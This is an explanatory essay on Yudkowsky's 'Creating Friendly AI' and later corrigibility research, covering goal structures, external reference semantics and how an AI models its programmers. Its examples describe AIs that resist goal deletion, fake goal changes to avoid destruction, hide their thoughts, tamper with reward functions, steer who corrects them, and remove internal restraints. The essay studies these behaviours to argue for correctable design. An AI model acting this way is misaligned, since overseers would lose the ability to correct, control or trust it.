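# Can a self-modifying AI outgrow its programmers' oversight and stay Friendly, and what must it understand about them?

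## The question and its origin

A Friendly AI, with a capital F, is an artificial intelligence that reliably acts to benefit people and not harm them, however capable it becomes. The term is technical, so a Friendly AI need not be warm or sociable. It belongs to a debate about self-modifying AI, also called seed AI, which can understand and rewrite its own code or training and so improve itself repeatedly. At first, people would oversee such a system, meaning they could observe it, correct it, retrain it or switch it off. But if it kept improving, it might surpass the people who oversee it. Could it then do without them and stay Friendly, and what would it first have to understand about them?

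Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) gave a long and fairly hopeful answer. He wrote it at 21 for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit he had helped found the year before, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute released version 1.0 on 15 June 2001, after circulating several drafts. The institute's stated goal was to build a self-improving AI, not only to study the idea, and Yudkowsky expected to lead the research once coding began, so the book is partly a plan of work. Its subject is narrower than the title suggests. It covers the architecture of goal systems, not how to make a machine intelligent or exactly what the machine should value, according to a summary on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research.

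By 2001, nobody had built a seed AI. Yudkowsky's nearest precedent was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. Eurisko consisted mostly of rules of thumb written as small pieces of code, some of which altered other rules. One alteration turned "investigate extreme cases" into a rule about cases close to extremes. Many alterations crashed, and the program discarded them. Eurisko had no general intelligence and changed itself more or less by mutation, whereas a seed AI would understand the reasons for its own design, so each improvement would leave it better able to make the next.

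### Supergoals and subgoals

The argument rests on a distinction between supergoals and subgoals, which Yudkowsky illustrated with a drive to work. A commuter opens the car door to get into the car, gets in to drive to work, drives to work to do her job, and does her job to make money. For most people the chain goes further, but suppose she wants money for its own sake. Money is then her supergoal, and everything before it is a subgoal, which she wants only because she expects it to serve the supergoal. If she loses her keys, she takes the train. She drops driving from the plan at once and has no reason to defend it, because she never valued it for its own sake.

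In arithmetic terms, a subgoal's value is the value of the outcome it leads to, multiplied by the chance that it will bring that outcome about. In Yudkowsky's figures, an outcome has a value of 14.81 and an event has an 83 per cent chance of bringing it about, so the event has a value of 0.83 × 14.81, or 12.29. If the outcome's value later falls to 10.06, the event's value falls to 8.35 without anyone having to adjust it separately.

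If the commuter could rewrite herself, she could install better driving skills, delete her fear of motorways, or delete her wish for money. She would probably make the first two changes because they serve her supergoal. The third would leave her poorer by the standard she holds now, so she has a reason not to make it. Yudkowsky wanted an AI with this structure and with Friendliness as its only supergoal. Self-improvement would be a subgoal, as driving is for the commuter, and the AI would pursue it only because it expected a more capable Friendly AI to do more good. When asked why such an AI would not change its goals, he answered that a Friendly AI would not want to, because it would foresee that unFriendly goals lead to unFriendly results.

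This is less circular than it sounds, but it assumes that the AI can predict what a change to itself will do. It also assumes that the original goals were right, and Yudkowsky thought programmer error nearly certain. He therefore spent little of the book on what a Friendly AI should do in particular cases. His working model was that it should fulfil people's requests and avoid causing pain, death or alteration that they had not chosen. He focused mostly on how an AI could learn Friendliness, and above all on how to build one that wants to learn it. Such an AI could repair its programmers' mistakes, which an AI without that wish would preserve.

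### Why restraint would not last

The obvious alternative is to control the AI from outside. Yudkowsky had two reasons for not relying on this, one stronger than the other.

One is the engineering rule of designing for conditions worse than those expected. A cautious forecaster of a toll bridge's revenue assumes half the expected traffic, while a cautious engineer designing the bridge assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it heavy trucks. Yudkowsky applied the engineer's caution to AI. A cautious forecaster might suppose that an AI would take months or years to pass human ability, that it would need people's help on the way, and that people could always shut it down. The designer should assume that it passes human ability in weeks or hours, directs its own changes, and gains enough physical power to ignore any bargain or threat. A design that works under those conditions should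 also work under milder ones, but the reverse may not hold.

The book therefore assumes, for design purposes, that no one can restrain such an AI by force. Yudkowsky also thought a very fast ascent was most likely, but the engineering rule does not depend on that forecast. If the ascent turns out to be slow, the rule supports adding good motives to outside restraint but does not justify removing the restraint.

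His other reason concerns restraints inside the machine, such as a block of code that forbids certain actions. He summed up his argument as "You cannot coerce a self-modifying AI." The AI can read and change all of its code, including the block. Over many rounds of rewriting, a component lasts only if the AI's picture of itself includes it and the AI's goals give some reason to keep it. Otherwise the AI will sooner or later remove it as dead code. By this reasoning, a prohibition that makes no sense to the AI survives only until the AI examines it.

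Yudkowsky compared this to code that makes an AI believe the sky is green and ignore all evidence to the contrary. A young AI will believe it, but an AI that can reflect on where its beliefs come from will notice the anomaly and correct it. The programmers could add a second prohibition to protect the first, and a third to cut off lines of thought that might threaten the second, but then every gain in the AI's intelligence becomes a danger to them. He wanted Friendliness to be like a fast sorting method, which an AI that wants to be efficient will eventually reinvent if someone deletes it.

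The argument seems sound for the AI it describes, which is mature, fully understands itself and can change any part of itself. Yudkowsky granted that it does not apply to young AIs, which lack the skill to find or remove what their programmers put in. It also does not apply to restraints outside the AI's reach, such as a power switch in another building. He needed the assumption about speed and power to rule those out.

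He still wanted safeguards, but ones that the AI would itself endorse. A young AI is untested, and if it judged itself as it would judge any other new AI, it should agree that it needs checking. It could, for instance, help build a log that records its thoughts in readable form on storage it cannot tamper with. If a later version went wrong, the log would show this before that version could hide anything. His plan calls for strong oversight early on and relies on the AI's agreement throughout.

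### The programmer "is not a black box"

If the AI is one day to manage without its programmers, how it understands them matters a great deal. Yudkowsky remarked that even a young AI may need to understand that the programmer "is not a black box". A black box is a device known only by its inputs and outputs. An AI that regarded its programmers as black boxes would see them only as a source of commands.

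Suppose an AI that treats its programmers' instructions only as commands receives one instruction on Monday and a conflicting one on Tuesday. It has no reason to prefer Tuesday's unless someone has added a bare rule that later commands win. It cannot see Tuesday's instruction as a correction, because a correction presupposes a mistake, and a mistake presupposes that the programmers were trying to do something. An AI that understands its programmers as reasoners knows that they have intentions, sometimes fail to carry them out, notice the failure and try again. It can therefore see that the later instruction usually deserves more weight, because the programmers have learned something in between.

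Yudkowsky proposed using a typing error to teach an AI the difference between what its programmer types and what she means. The programmer means to tell the AI that it has been Friendly, but types "Fierndly". She then corrects the word and explains that her finger slipped. To understand this, the AI has to suppose that she had an intention before she typed, that some stray cause changed what she typed, and that she compared the result with what she had meant. An AI clever enough to follow this would already have guessed the word, but Yudkowsky thought it should probably wait for her to confirm the guess before acting on it.

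Yudkowsky's next step, harder than handling typing errors, was to teach the AI to recognize when a programmer's decision rests on a plain factual error. His example elsewhere in the book, of a planet whose people fight bitterly over which side of the road to drive on, shows what this could involve. Both factions want fewer accidents but disagree about which side is safer. Suppose a programmer from one faction tells a traffic-control AI to keep all cars on the right, and evidence later shows that the left is safer. An AI that knows only the command will keep cars on the right, but one that knows she gave it to prevent accidents can see that the left would serve her purpose better.

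That last case accounts for much of the design's appeal and much of its danger. The understanding that lets an AI correct a mistaken instruction also lets it set aside a sound one. The programmer may have had a reason for driving on the right that she never mentioned or could not have put into words. The AI may have trouble telling a human error from a human value it has failed to grasp. Asking before acting helps only while there is someone to ask and the AI thinks the answer is worth having.

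### Two kinds of independence

Yudkowsky used similar words for two ways an AI can become independent of its programmers. It may need no further instructions, or its final goals may not depend on which particular people built it. From here on, "programmer-independence" means only the second.

Yudkowsky used another traffic-control AI, less sophisticated than a Friendly one, to illustrate that an AI need not have instructions to act. Its programmers never give it a general rule, but tell it separately for each vehicle that the vehicle should travel to its destination at 40 miles per hour. After some four thousand such statements, vehicle 4,145 comes up just after a falling refrigerator has struck all the programmers. Suppose the AI sees a 10 per cent chance that the right treatment of a vehicle is already settled before anyone announces it, and a 10 per cent chance that the programmers would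 have announced the usual 40. Together these give a 1 per cent chance that sending the vehicle off at 40 is right, which is enough for the AI to do so if nothing weighs against it. The AI has then acted without an instruction, though everything it relied on came from the programmers. Yudkowsky described this as a very small amount of independence, and only from additional intervention.

An AI is programmer-independent if a different team would have produced the same result. Every AI gets its starting point from its programmers, but Yudkowsky's ideal was that any team that got enough right at the start would produce the same AI, "the Friendly AI". He therefore wanted its goals to rest on what human beings have in common, not on the programmers' personal beliefs and tastes. His standard for the perfect case was that the AI does the right thing even if all of its programmers are wrong about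 what that is.

An AI could have either kind of independence without the other. Two copies of the traffic AI, one with programmers who favour 40 miles per hour and one with programmers who favour 30, could run for a century without further instructions and still disagree, because each keeps its makers' preference. These AIs need no instructions, but their goals are not programmer-independent. Conversely, an AI might arrive at the same goals under any competent team but have to keep asking what those goals require on an ordinary day, because it cannot yet work that out itself. Yudkowsky's young AI was supposed to be something like this. It aims at an ideal that belongs to no single programmer, and in the meantime it follows human decisions even when they look wrong to it, after objecting as strongly as it can.

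The distinction matters because programmers can tell that an AI has stopped asking for instructions much more easily than they can tell whether it has found something that people in general would endorse or has merely settled into the habits of one team. An AI with both kinds of independence might still be under oversight. People can keep the power to correct a system that no longer needs their advice, though whether they should is a separate question.

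### Four positions and two disputes

In 2001, Yudkowsky held that an AI should be designed to outgrow oversight, deferring to its programmers while it is young and relying on its own understanding of Friendliness once it is mature. Some later researchers model the AI as uncertain about what people want, which gives it a reason to defer that weakens as it learns. Others hold that an AI should always remain corrigible, meaning disposed to accept and assist correction, including shutdown, however much it has learned. A fourth position is that people should give an AI more independence gradually, as evidence builds that it deserves trust.

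These positions differ partly in how much risk their supporters would accept, but they also rest on different answers to two factual questions. The first is whether an AI's goals survive self-modification. If they tend to shift a little with each rewrite, an AI that began as Friendly may not remain so, and by the time anyone notices, nobody may be able to correct it. The second is whether an AI can work out what people meant from what they say and do. If it cannot, no amount of study will let it replace its programmers, because their words and actions don't contain what it most needs to learn from them.

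## Why an AI unsure of its goals accepts correction

The commuter who wants money for its own sake has a reason to keep that wish. An AI would have the same reason to keep a supergoal, even one its programmers got wrong. Yudkowsky expected programmers to get some supergoals wrong, so he needed a design in which the AI works hard for its supergoals but still lets people change them.

### Why a certain AI resists

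Suppose an AI has three supergoals, G1, G2 and G3, and no doubt about any of them. Its programmers decide that G3 was a mistake and try to delete it. The AI uses its current goals to compare the two possible outcomes. If it blocks the deletion, it will keep working for all three goals and expects to fulfil them all. If it allows the deletion, it will work only for G1 and G2 and expects to fulfil only those two. It therefore blocks the deletion, even if it has no pride or instinct for survival.

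Yudkowsky noted as an exception that an AI facing destruction might change its goals to avoid it, but would do better to fake the change if it thought the deception would go undetected. He did not recommend using threats.

Subgoals do not cause this problem, and the AI can even approve in advance of dropping one. It can foresee that evidence against the link between a subgoal and G1 will tend to appear only if the link really is weak, so a rule to drop the subgoal when such evidence appears serves G1. Yudkowsky wanted supergoals to be open to revision in the same way, which is possible only if a supergoal can be mistaken.

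### Goals as hypotheses

He called his solution external reference semantics. The AI treats its stated goals as hypotheses about an ideal outside itself, and what its programmers say as evidence about that ideal. The name includes "semantics" because the solution depends on what the AI takes its goal to refer to. Suppose the AI stores its idea of Friendliness as concept G0025, which contains a description like "fulfil people's requests and don't override their choices". Its programmers could connect that concept to its goal in three ways.

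The programmers could tell the AI to achieve whatever G0025 contains. An AI that can edit its own concepts could then replace the description in G0025 with something easier, and it would still be achieving whatever G0025 contains. Researchers call this wireheading. Something like it happened in Lenat's program Eurisko, where one rule earned nearly the highest possible score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture. Lenat stopped such tricks by sealing off a small part of the code from the rest, which Yudkowsky thought would work only while an AI was young.

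Alternatively, the programmers could make the description itself the goal. The AI would then gain nothing by editing the concept, because making the description easier to satisfy would not fulfill people's requests. But the AI would be as certain of its goals as the one with G1, G2 and G3, and would protect the description from its programmers as firmly as from its own errors.

Under external reference semantics, the AI aims at actual Friendliness and treats the description as its best current estimate, with a probability of 92 per cent in Yudkowsky's illustration. Editing the estimate doesn't change Friendliness itself. An AI can easily change the colour in its concept of the sky from blue to green, but it won't expect the sky to change if it understands that the concept refers to something outside itself. But a correction from the programmers is worth having because it improves the estimate.

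*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes a small grid world in which similar agent designs behave differently. An agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants only diamonds, but the agent's reward function, the code that scores its results, at first rewards rocks by mistake. If the agent visits the user's square, the user corrects the function. The agent can also change the function without the user by stepping on two other squares. An agent that maximises the reward it receives does best by changing the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collecting everything. An agent that judges the future by its present reward function, and foresees that a correction would change its later behaviour, avoids the user and collects rocks. An agent that aims for the reward the user intended, and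 treats the user as a trustworthy source about it, visits the user as soon as possible and then collects diamonds.

An agent can also reach this last result without uncertainty. Everitt and colleagues described one that plans as though nobody will ever change its reward function. It therefore doesn't avoid the user, and it too ends up collecting diamonds. But it has no reason to seek the user out, whereas Yudkowsky wanted an AI that would look for correction.

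According to *Creating Friendly AI*, Alex_Altair's Alignment Forum summary of the book, an AI needs this design only once it can resist changes to its supergoals or form the idea that it should. Daniel Dewey proposed a later version of the general approach in 2011, according to LessWrong's *value learning*. His agent considers every possible set of goals and weights each by its probability.

### How much a programmer's word counts

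If a programmer's statement is evidence, the AI needs a way to judge how strong that evidence is. Yudkowsky applied Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, by counting possible worlds.

An AI is considering an action, X, and thinks it 90 per cent likely that X is Friendly. It imagines 100,000 possible worlds, with X Friendly in 90,000 and unFriendly in 10,000. If X is Friendly, the AI expects an 80 per cent chance that its programmer will say so and a one in 10,000 chance that she will mistakenly object; otherwise she will say nothing. If X is unFriendly, it expects a 90 per cent chance that she will object, a 1 per cent chance that she will mistakenly approve, and a 9 per cent chance that she will say nothing. The worlds then divide as follows.

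| What the programmer does | Worlds where X is Friendly | Worlds where X is unFriendly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves of X | 72,000 | 100 | 72,100 |
| Objects to X | 9 | 9,000 | 9,009 |
| Says nothing | 17,991 | 900 | 18,891 |
| Total | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

If the programmer approves, the AI can rule out every world in which she did something else. X is Friendly in 72,000 of the 72,100 worlds that remain, so the AI's confidence that X is Friendly rises from 90 to 99.86 per cent. If she objects, X is unFriendly in 9,000 of the 9,009 remaining worlds, so the AI is now 99.90 per cent sure that X is unFriendly. If she says nothing, X is Friendly in 17,991 of the 18,891 remaining worlds, so the AI's confidence that X is Friendly rises to 95.24 per cent. Silence counts as slight approval because she would probably have objected to something bad.

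One sentence from the programmer can thus overturn a belief that the AI held with 90 per cent confidence, because she so rarely objects by mistake. How often she speaks matters much less. Yudkowsky admitted that he made up the numbers, though he chose their proportions deliberately, and the result is sensitive to them. If she objected mistakenly once in a hundred times instead of once in 10,000, her objection would leave the AI about 91 per cent sure that X was unFriendly. If she did so once in ten times, the AI would think X equally likely to be Friendly or unFriendly.

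The AI's willingness to accept correction depends heavily on its estimate of how often its programmers are wrong. It can't measure their error rate the way someone measures a thermometer's error, by comparing readings with the true temperature, because it has no independent reading of Friendliness to compare with their verdicts. Everitt and colleagues identified the same difficulty in their own version of the design. The agent never observes the intended reward directly, so it can't learn from its data how people's statements relate to that reward. The designer has to specify the relationship, and the agent's conclusions are very sensitive to that choice.

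The difficulty is smaller for factual advice, which an AI can check more easily than claims about what is Friendly. Yudkowsky expected programmers to tell a young AI many things that it could not yet work out, which he called programmer affirmations. One was that curiosity leads to discoveries. An AI that gave this a 10 per cent chance would move to 99.90 per cent on hearing it from a programmer, by the same arithmetic as before. The belief could also survive many failures if the programmers explained that curiosity rarely leads to a discovery but that the discoveries are very valuable. If curiosity succeeds once in a thousand tries and the AI starts out 98 per cent confident, it takes 947 failures in a row to bring its confidence down to 95 per cent, and 6,086 to bring it down to 10 per cent. In time the AI will have enough experience to confirm or reject the advice itself, and it will no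 longer matter that a programmer once gave it.

### The cost of losing contact

Uncertainty also gives the AI a reason to stay in contact with its programmers. Suppose a plan has a 90 per cent chance of fitting the AI's current description of Friendliness, and the description has a 90 per cent chance of being right. If a plan that fits a wrong description has no chance of being Friendly, this plan has an 81 per cent chance. The doubt about the description doesn't change most decisions. A rival plan with an 80 per cent chance of fitting has a 72 per cent chance of being Friendly, so the first plan is still better.

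The doubt does matter when a choice affects what the AI will be able to learn. Suppose it could finish a job a little sooner by cutting off contact with its programmers. It would then lose its best chance of finding out whether its description is among the 10 per cent that are wrong, and its future self would be less likely to act well. The AI can see this without knowing what it has got wrong, as long as it expects that a better-informed version of itself would do better by the true standard, whatever that is.

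Yudkowsky also gave a version of this argument for an AI too simple to reason so abstractly. The AI considers two possibilities, that Friendliness is X and that Friendliness is Y. In either case, it has a 90 per cent chance of choosing correctly if it asks the programmers and a 50 per cent chance if it doesn't. The AI can therefore decide to ask without knowing which possibility is true.

London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, proved a related result for an agent that can clarify its own values before it acts. An agent that chooses a vaguely described option has to accept the average of everything the description covers. If it looks more closely first, it can pick out the best part, so it should expect to gain. The proof assumes that the agent is unsure what it will find, and that its present valuation of each option equals the average of the valuations it expects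 to have after reflecting. Under those conditions, looking more closely at its best option has a strictly positive expected value, not counting the time and effort it takes.

The result helps Yudkowsky's case, but it concerns an agent that consults its own values, and he needed one that would consult other people. Uncertainty alone doesn't make an AI do that. An AI unsure whether it wanted paperclips or staples would have no reason to ask what people wanted. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) makes this point about the off-switch game, a later model in which an AI unsure of a person's goals accepts being switched off. The AI in that model is already trying to serve the person, and building such an AI is a difficult open problem. Likewise, external reference semantics explains why an AI that aims at Friendliness would accept correction about what Friendliness is, but the programmers still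 have to make it aim at Friendliness.

### Unity of will

An AI might value its programmers' advice and still disagree with them about safeguards, especially safeguards against itself. Yudkowsky thought people expect this disagreement because humans automatically adjust self-centred advice to put themselves at the centre. If John Doe tells Sally Smith that his philosophy is "look out for John Doe", she will hear it as a suggestion to look out for Sally Smith. An AI has no need to make this adjustment unless someone builds the habit in. If the programmers and the AI all think about the AI in the third person, they should reach much the same view of how far to trust it. Yudkowsky called this agreement "unity of will".

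The AI can then weigh a safeguard's benefits against its drawbacks. Suppose a safeguard loses one unit of value if the AI is Friendly, because it slows the AI down, and saves a hundred units if the AI has gone wrong. The AI should want the safeguard whenever it thinks the chance that it has gone wrong is above about 1 per cent, and a new, untested AI could hardly put that chance lower.

Concealment is a harder case. The programmers correct the AI by observing it, comparing what they see with their own better understanding of Friendliness, and then making a change. An AI that hides its thoughts breaks this process, which it relies on to become Friendlier. Yudkowsky allowed that hiding could sometimes be right, for example if the programmers had badly misunderstood the AI and were about to spoil it. But an AI that had gone wrong might justify hiding in the same way. So he proposed that the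 AI consider a future version of itself, knowing only that this version has decided to hide its thoughts. That version is more likely to have gone wrong than to have found one of the rare good reasons to hide. The present AI should therefore want a safeguard that its future self can't defeat, even one that would also block the rare justified case.

Small disagreements will remain, but Yudkowsky expected them to stay small because cooperation is valuable to the AI, so it will not break with its programmers over a minor difference, and because many disagreements should be resolved as both sides learn more. If the AI thinks the sky is sea-green and the programmers think it is turquoise, both can look again, and neither has much reason to force the issue in the meantime. A dispute becomes urgent only when something important is immediately at stake, such as a life, or when the programmers are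 about to make a change that the AI could never repair.

The example of the sky makes this look easier than it is. Two parties who disagree about a colour can look at it, but it is less clear what they could check to settle a disagreement about Friendliness. Yudkowsky's answer involved the causes behind people's moral judgements, which he called shapers. Unity of will depends on that answer more than the example suggests.

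### Four conversations about copying the programmer

Attaching probabilities to an AI's goals is not enough to make it accept correction. Yudkowsky showed what else is needed in four short comic dialogues titled "Why Structure Matters". In each, a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and the AI concludes that it should turn the universe into copies of him.

In the first dialogue, the programmer protests that he didn't mean that and tries to revise the goal. The AI points out that a revision would reduce the number of copies, and carries on. It is certain of its goal, so it treats the correction as an obstacle.

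The programmer then adds a higher goal, which the AI understands as maximising his satisfaction with its goals. The AI now gives up the copies without complaint, but decides to rewire his brain to make him as satisfied as possible. He objects that the things he is satisfied with are what matter. The AI agrees that he is unhappy about the plan, but assures him that the rewiring will soon make him happy with it.

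The AI in the third dialogue understands why the programmer's words matter. He is usually a fair guide to what a sane version of himself would want, and if he changes his mind, he has probably learned something. The AI agrees to revise its goals, but it has already transformed the Midwest during the conversation.

The AI stops to think before it acts only in the fourth scenario. It has practised on similar cases and knows that it has misunderstood its goals before. Checking will take ten seconds and will save the Midwest if the AI is wrong. It asks whether the programmer really wants the universe turned into copies of him, learns that he does not, and becomes more inclined to ask next time.

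The third AI accepted correction and still did terrible damage, so an AI that accepts correction must also ask before doing anything drastic. The second dialogue shows a subtler fault, which an AI could easily have even if its goals had probabilities. Suppose the AI's programmers raise or lower those probabilities by pressing buttons marked "good" and "bad". If the AI adopts whatever goal the buttons favour, it has a reason to manipulate the buttons or the people pressing them. Yudkowsky argued that such an AI is no different from one whose goals have strengths that rise and fall with events, and that calling a strength a probability does not make it one. The programmer's answer has to give the AI information about its goal, because an AI whose goal is set by the answer will try to control the answer.

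Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) formalized this in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. In their example, a child can't decide between becoming a banker and becoming a doctor, and will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Success is easier for a banker, so a child who wants to be a banker gets 10 points for succeeding, while a child who wants to be a doctor gets 1. If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it can choose its goal by choosing whom to ask, and it asks its mother. It does this even if it loses a point by asking her, because 9 is still more than 1, although the lost point leaves it worse off by the standards of either career.

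They then trained simulated agents on a small grid with a parent on either side, money to the north and a stethoscope to the south. They treated the mother's answer as the correct one. In one version both parents would say "doctor", and the agent's model of the situation already reflected this. An agent whose goal changed only when it heard an answer learned not to ask. Until it asked, its goal was half banker and half doctor, and going straight for the money scored 4.9 points by that goal but -0.1 by the correct one. A second agent, whose goal was whatever the mother would say if asked, went directly to the stethoscope and scored 0.9.

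The second agent's design suggests a general remedy. Armstrong and colleagues imagined telling an AI to pursue the goal that someone would have written in an envelope an hour from now if nobody had switched the AI on. The AI could still open the envelope and write in it, but that would give it no information about what would otherwise have been there. They conceded, however, that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, the AI will almost certainly be able to steer it. To build a process that the AI can't steer, designers must rigorously define a great deal in advance, including what counts as asking and what counts as a parent. This is a problem for Yudkowsky, whose programmers were supposed to keep correcting the AI as it grew. He could reply that they would be correcting its beliefs about a fixed ideal, but they would still have to define the link between their words and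 that ideal correctly from the start.

Even an AI that treats answers purely as evidence could go too far in collecting it. Everitt and colleagues gave the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user to find out more about what the user wants. The agent has not yet learned that the user would object to this method, even though it isn't trying to change the answer.

### When the programmers vouch for themselves

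A young AI believes its programmers are reliable mainly because they have told it so. Yudkowsky acknowledged that this is circular, but argued that it does no harm as long as the programmers really are reliable. The AI can partly check whether they are. If they label a hundred factual statements 95 per cent certain and 95 turn out to be right, they have earned some trust. Exaggerating their certainty would not help them, because if one in five of the statements they call 99 per cent certain turns out false, the AI will learn to read "99 per cent" as "80 per cent".

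The programmers' reassurance can't remove a doubt that the AI has formed on independent grounds. Suppose the AI reads widely about human nature on the internet and concludes that there is at least a 0.2 per cent chance that its programmers' biases have led them to overstate everything, including their own reliability. Assuring it that they can be trusted doesn't reduce the doubt, because untrustworthy programmers would say the same. The AI will therefore never be more than 99.8 per cent sure of anything on their word alone. Putting the assurance into the source code wouldn't help for long, because the AI will eventually realise that the programmers wrote the code.

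A doubt of 0.2 per cent is harmless in itself, because a young AI should think itself much more likely to be deluded than its programmers, and so will keep preferring their judgement to its own. Ordinary mistakes are manageable too. If the programmers are wrong about one question, the AI can usually check it using methods they taught it, because the mistake is largely independent of those methods.

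A lie is worse because it has a motive, which may have shaped other statements too. An AI that catches its programmers lying has to suspect that they also lied about how to detect lies and whether to trust them. If the lie concerns something basic to the AI's goals, and the programmers told further lies to protect the first, the AI may have to throw out nearly everything they taught it. Yudkowsky called this a philosophical crisis. It resembles a catastrophic failure of Friendliness, except that the AI is reasoning correctly, and a person who followed the reasoning would find no error.

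Yudkowsky advised programmers not to lie to the AI, but AI developers have not followed this advice. According to Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems*, people routinely lie to AI systems when testing how they behave, and developers have extensive control over what the systems see and believe. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* defends testing on made-up scenarios as reasonable but accepts that an AI would be justified in distrusting what people tell it as a result. Both favour a policy that sets out when people will be honest with AI systems. Most of these lies presumably concern invented situations rather than the foundations of an AI's goals, so they are much less serious than the betrayal Yudkowsky had in mind. But they make a programmer's statements weaker evidence of what is true, and his arithmetic depends on that evidence.

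He hoped three things might help an AI through a philosophical crisis. The first was sheer intelligence. The second was causal validity semantics, a further layer of design under which the AI would see even its own code as the work of fallible people. The third was practice, in what he called wisdom tournaments. The AI would work out how it would have handled a problem without some of its current knowledge, such as the knowledge that its goals might be wrong, and would look for general habits of thought that would have helped it succeed. The obvious way to do this is to run a damaged copy of the AI and watch it, but he thought this "vastly unsafe" and was not sure how to avoid the danger.

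None of these would restore the AI's trust in people who had lied to it about its goals. Its next step would depend on whether it knew anything about Friendliness that it hadn't accepted only because they said so.

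## What the AI must know about its programmers to do without them

An AI that treats its programmers' words as evidence about Friendliness still needs the programmers to supply that evidence. To do without the programmers, it has to know what causes them to say what they say. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to build an increasingly detailed model of its programmers, with each addition letting it correct a kind of mistake it couldn't detect before.

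### From keystrokes to intentions

The AI's crudest model of its programmers contains only a keyboard. The AI gives some weight to each typed sentence, but it can't recognize a typing error because the model contains nothing that the typing was supposed to match.

The "Fierndly" exercise is meant to supply that idea. Yudkowsky chose it on the principle that the way to teach a distinction is to find a case where it makes a difference. An AI that follows the programmer's keystrokes behaves just like one that follows her intentions, except when she mistypes.

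The lesson is about what Yudkowsky called extraneous causes, which he illustrated with the AI's own typing. Suppose the AI is typing "friendly" and has reached "fr" when something puts a "q" on the screen. It might check whether "frqendly" is an improvement. Unless it finds a specific reason to think so, it should delete the "q" and keep typing, because the letter came from outside its plan. The AI should understand "Fierndly" in the same way.

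An AI that understands why later instructions usually outweigh earlier ones can recognize when they may not. If a short remark would overturn much of its earlier teaching, the AI should doubt the remark and ask about it before going on.

### When the programmer has her facts wrong

The programmer can also type exactly what she means and still be mistaken. To recognize this, the AI has to treat her as a system with parts rather than a single object, which Yudkowsky thought was perhaps the largest step of all. He would begin with beliefs that later evidence had plainly disproved, since those mistakes are the hardest to dispute.

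He described the correction in general terms. The programmer says that A is moral. The AI works out that she reached A from B, which is one of her shapers, and C, which is a factual error. It keeps B, replaces C with the true belief D, and draws a new conclusion, E, from B and D.

One of his sillier examples fits this pattern. Someone proposes that a Friendly AI should give half weight to the wishes of people whose surnames begin with P, because they are responsible for 90 per cent of all mime performances and deserve what they get. B is the principle that anyone singled out for different treatment must have done something to warrant it, and C is the figure for mime. If the AI corrects the figure and keeps the principle, it concludes that these people count as much as anyone else. But if the figure had been right, the AI would still have had to decide whether mime deserves punishment.

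*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives a cleaner case. Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who hands him box A does what he asked without helping him. Even here, recognizing the mistake doesn't determine how to respond. The helper could tell Fred, let him look inside both boxes, quietly move the diamond, or let him choose badly so that he learns to be more careful. Yudkowsky thought that if Fred said he had heard the argument and still disagreed, another person should accept his choice, because people are bad at working out what others would want and too fond of interfering. He did not think the same precautions would suit a far more powerful helper.

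The method also assumes that the AI has correctly divided the programmer's thinking into B and C. Different combinations of values and beliefs can produce the same sentence, and a later impossibility result about inferring preferences starts from this fact. Yudkowsky relied on the AI's ability to ask questions and its general knowledge of people.

### Reasons she cannot state

Questions help less when the programmer doesn't know the answer. She may be sure that something is a bad idea and be able to give a reason, but suspect it isn't her only one. Yudkowsky handles this with an "anchor", a pointer to whatever was going on in her mind when she made the judgement. The AI follows the pointer by asking her probing questions or by reasoning from what it knows about human beings. Yudkowsky also mentioned that a superintelligence might scan her brain, mainly to show that the pointer refers to a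 physical fact, which the AI can get right or wrong.

Suppose the programmers tell an AI not to read employees' private letters because it would waste time, and the AI later becomes fast enough to read them without wasting any. If wasted time was the only support for the rule, the AI no longer has a reason to follow it. But if the programmers marked the rule with a negative anchor, the AI supposes that a better reason probably exists and looks for it. It may then discover that the rule protects the employees' privacy, which the programmers hadn't thought to mention.

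A positive anchor marks something as desirable for reasons not fully known, and Yudkowsky thought it needed more caution. An AI that already knows the conclusion may accept any argument that leads to it. It should instead look for the causes that were actually in the programmer's mind.

With an anchor, the programmers ask the AI to find an explanation they don't have, whereas with the programmer affirmations of its early education, they have an explanation and ask the AI to trust them until they give it.

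Yudkowsky advised against attaching the strongest possible anchor to a rule like "Don't kill humans". The AI would take the anchor as a sign that the programmer is unsure of her reasons, when she is sure of them and only afraid of what would happen if the AI dropped the rule. If she anchors everything that worries her, the AI will correctly trace all the anchors to her nervousness. If it then finds independent grounds for thinking the nervousness misplaced, all the anchors will weaken at once.

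### Where moral judgements come from

So far the AI can repair particular judgements. To make new ones, it needs to know what produces them.

An AI can begin to act without its programmers while knowing little about them. The traffic AI that sent vehicle 4,145 on its way at 40 miles per hour had only ever received separate instructions for separate vehicles, so it had to assume that the instructions had something in common. Yudkowsky described several grounds for assuming this. The AI might think that the right way to treat a vehicle doesn't change when someone announces it, in which case a forecast of the announcement is already evidence. It might look for the simplest pattern that fits its instructions, much as a person shown a grid of ten thousand letters, all Cs except for one D, wonders where the D came from. Or it might reason that the programmers plainly have one general rule in their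 heads and derive each instruction from it, which makes the rule better evidence than any single instruction.

An AI that reasons in any of these ways can discount what it is told. If it is told with a confidence of 0.001 per cent that vehicle 4,145 should travel at 39 miles per hour, it will still think 40 more likely. Yudkowsky could find only one exotic design that would form no expectations. That AI would define the right speed as whatever the programmers say, from the moment they say it, which would give it a strong reason to take control of what they say.

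An AI that reasons about the rule in the programmers' heads can then ask why they hold it, which leads to shapers. Yudkowsky wanted to give the AI the programmers' moral conclusions and their whole way of reaching them. The belief that all people count equally is a shaper. It rests on another shaper he called moral symmetry, the requirement that any exception to equal treatment be justified by a reason anyone could apply. He traced moral symmetry partly to the way people think about causes and partly to the evolution of argument. John Doe can't persuade Sally Smith by pointing out that a plan is good for John Doe, so he has to use considerations that also move her.

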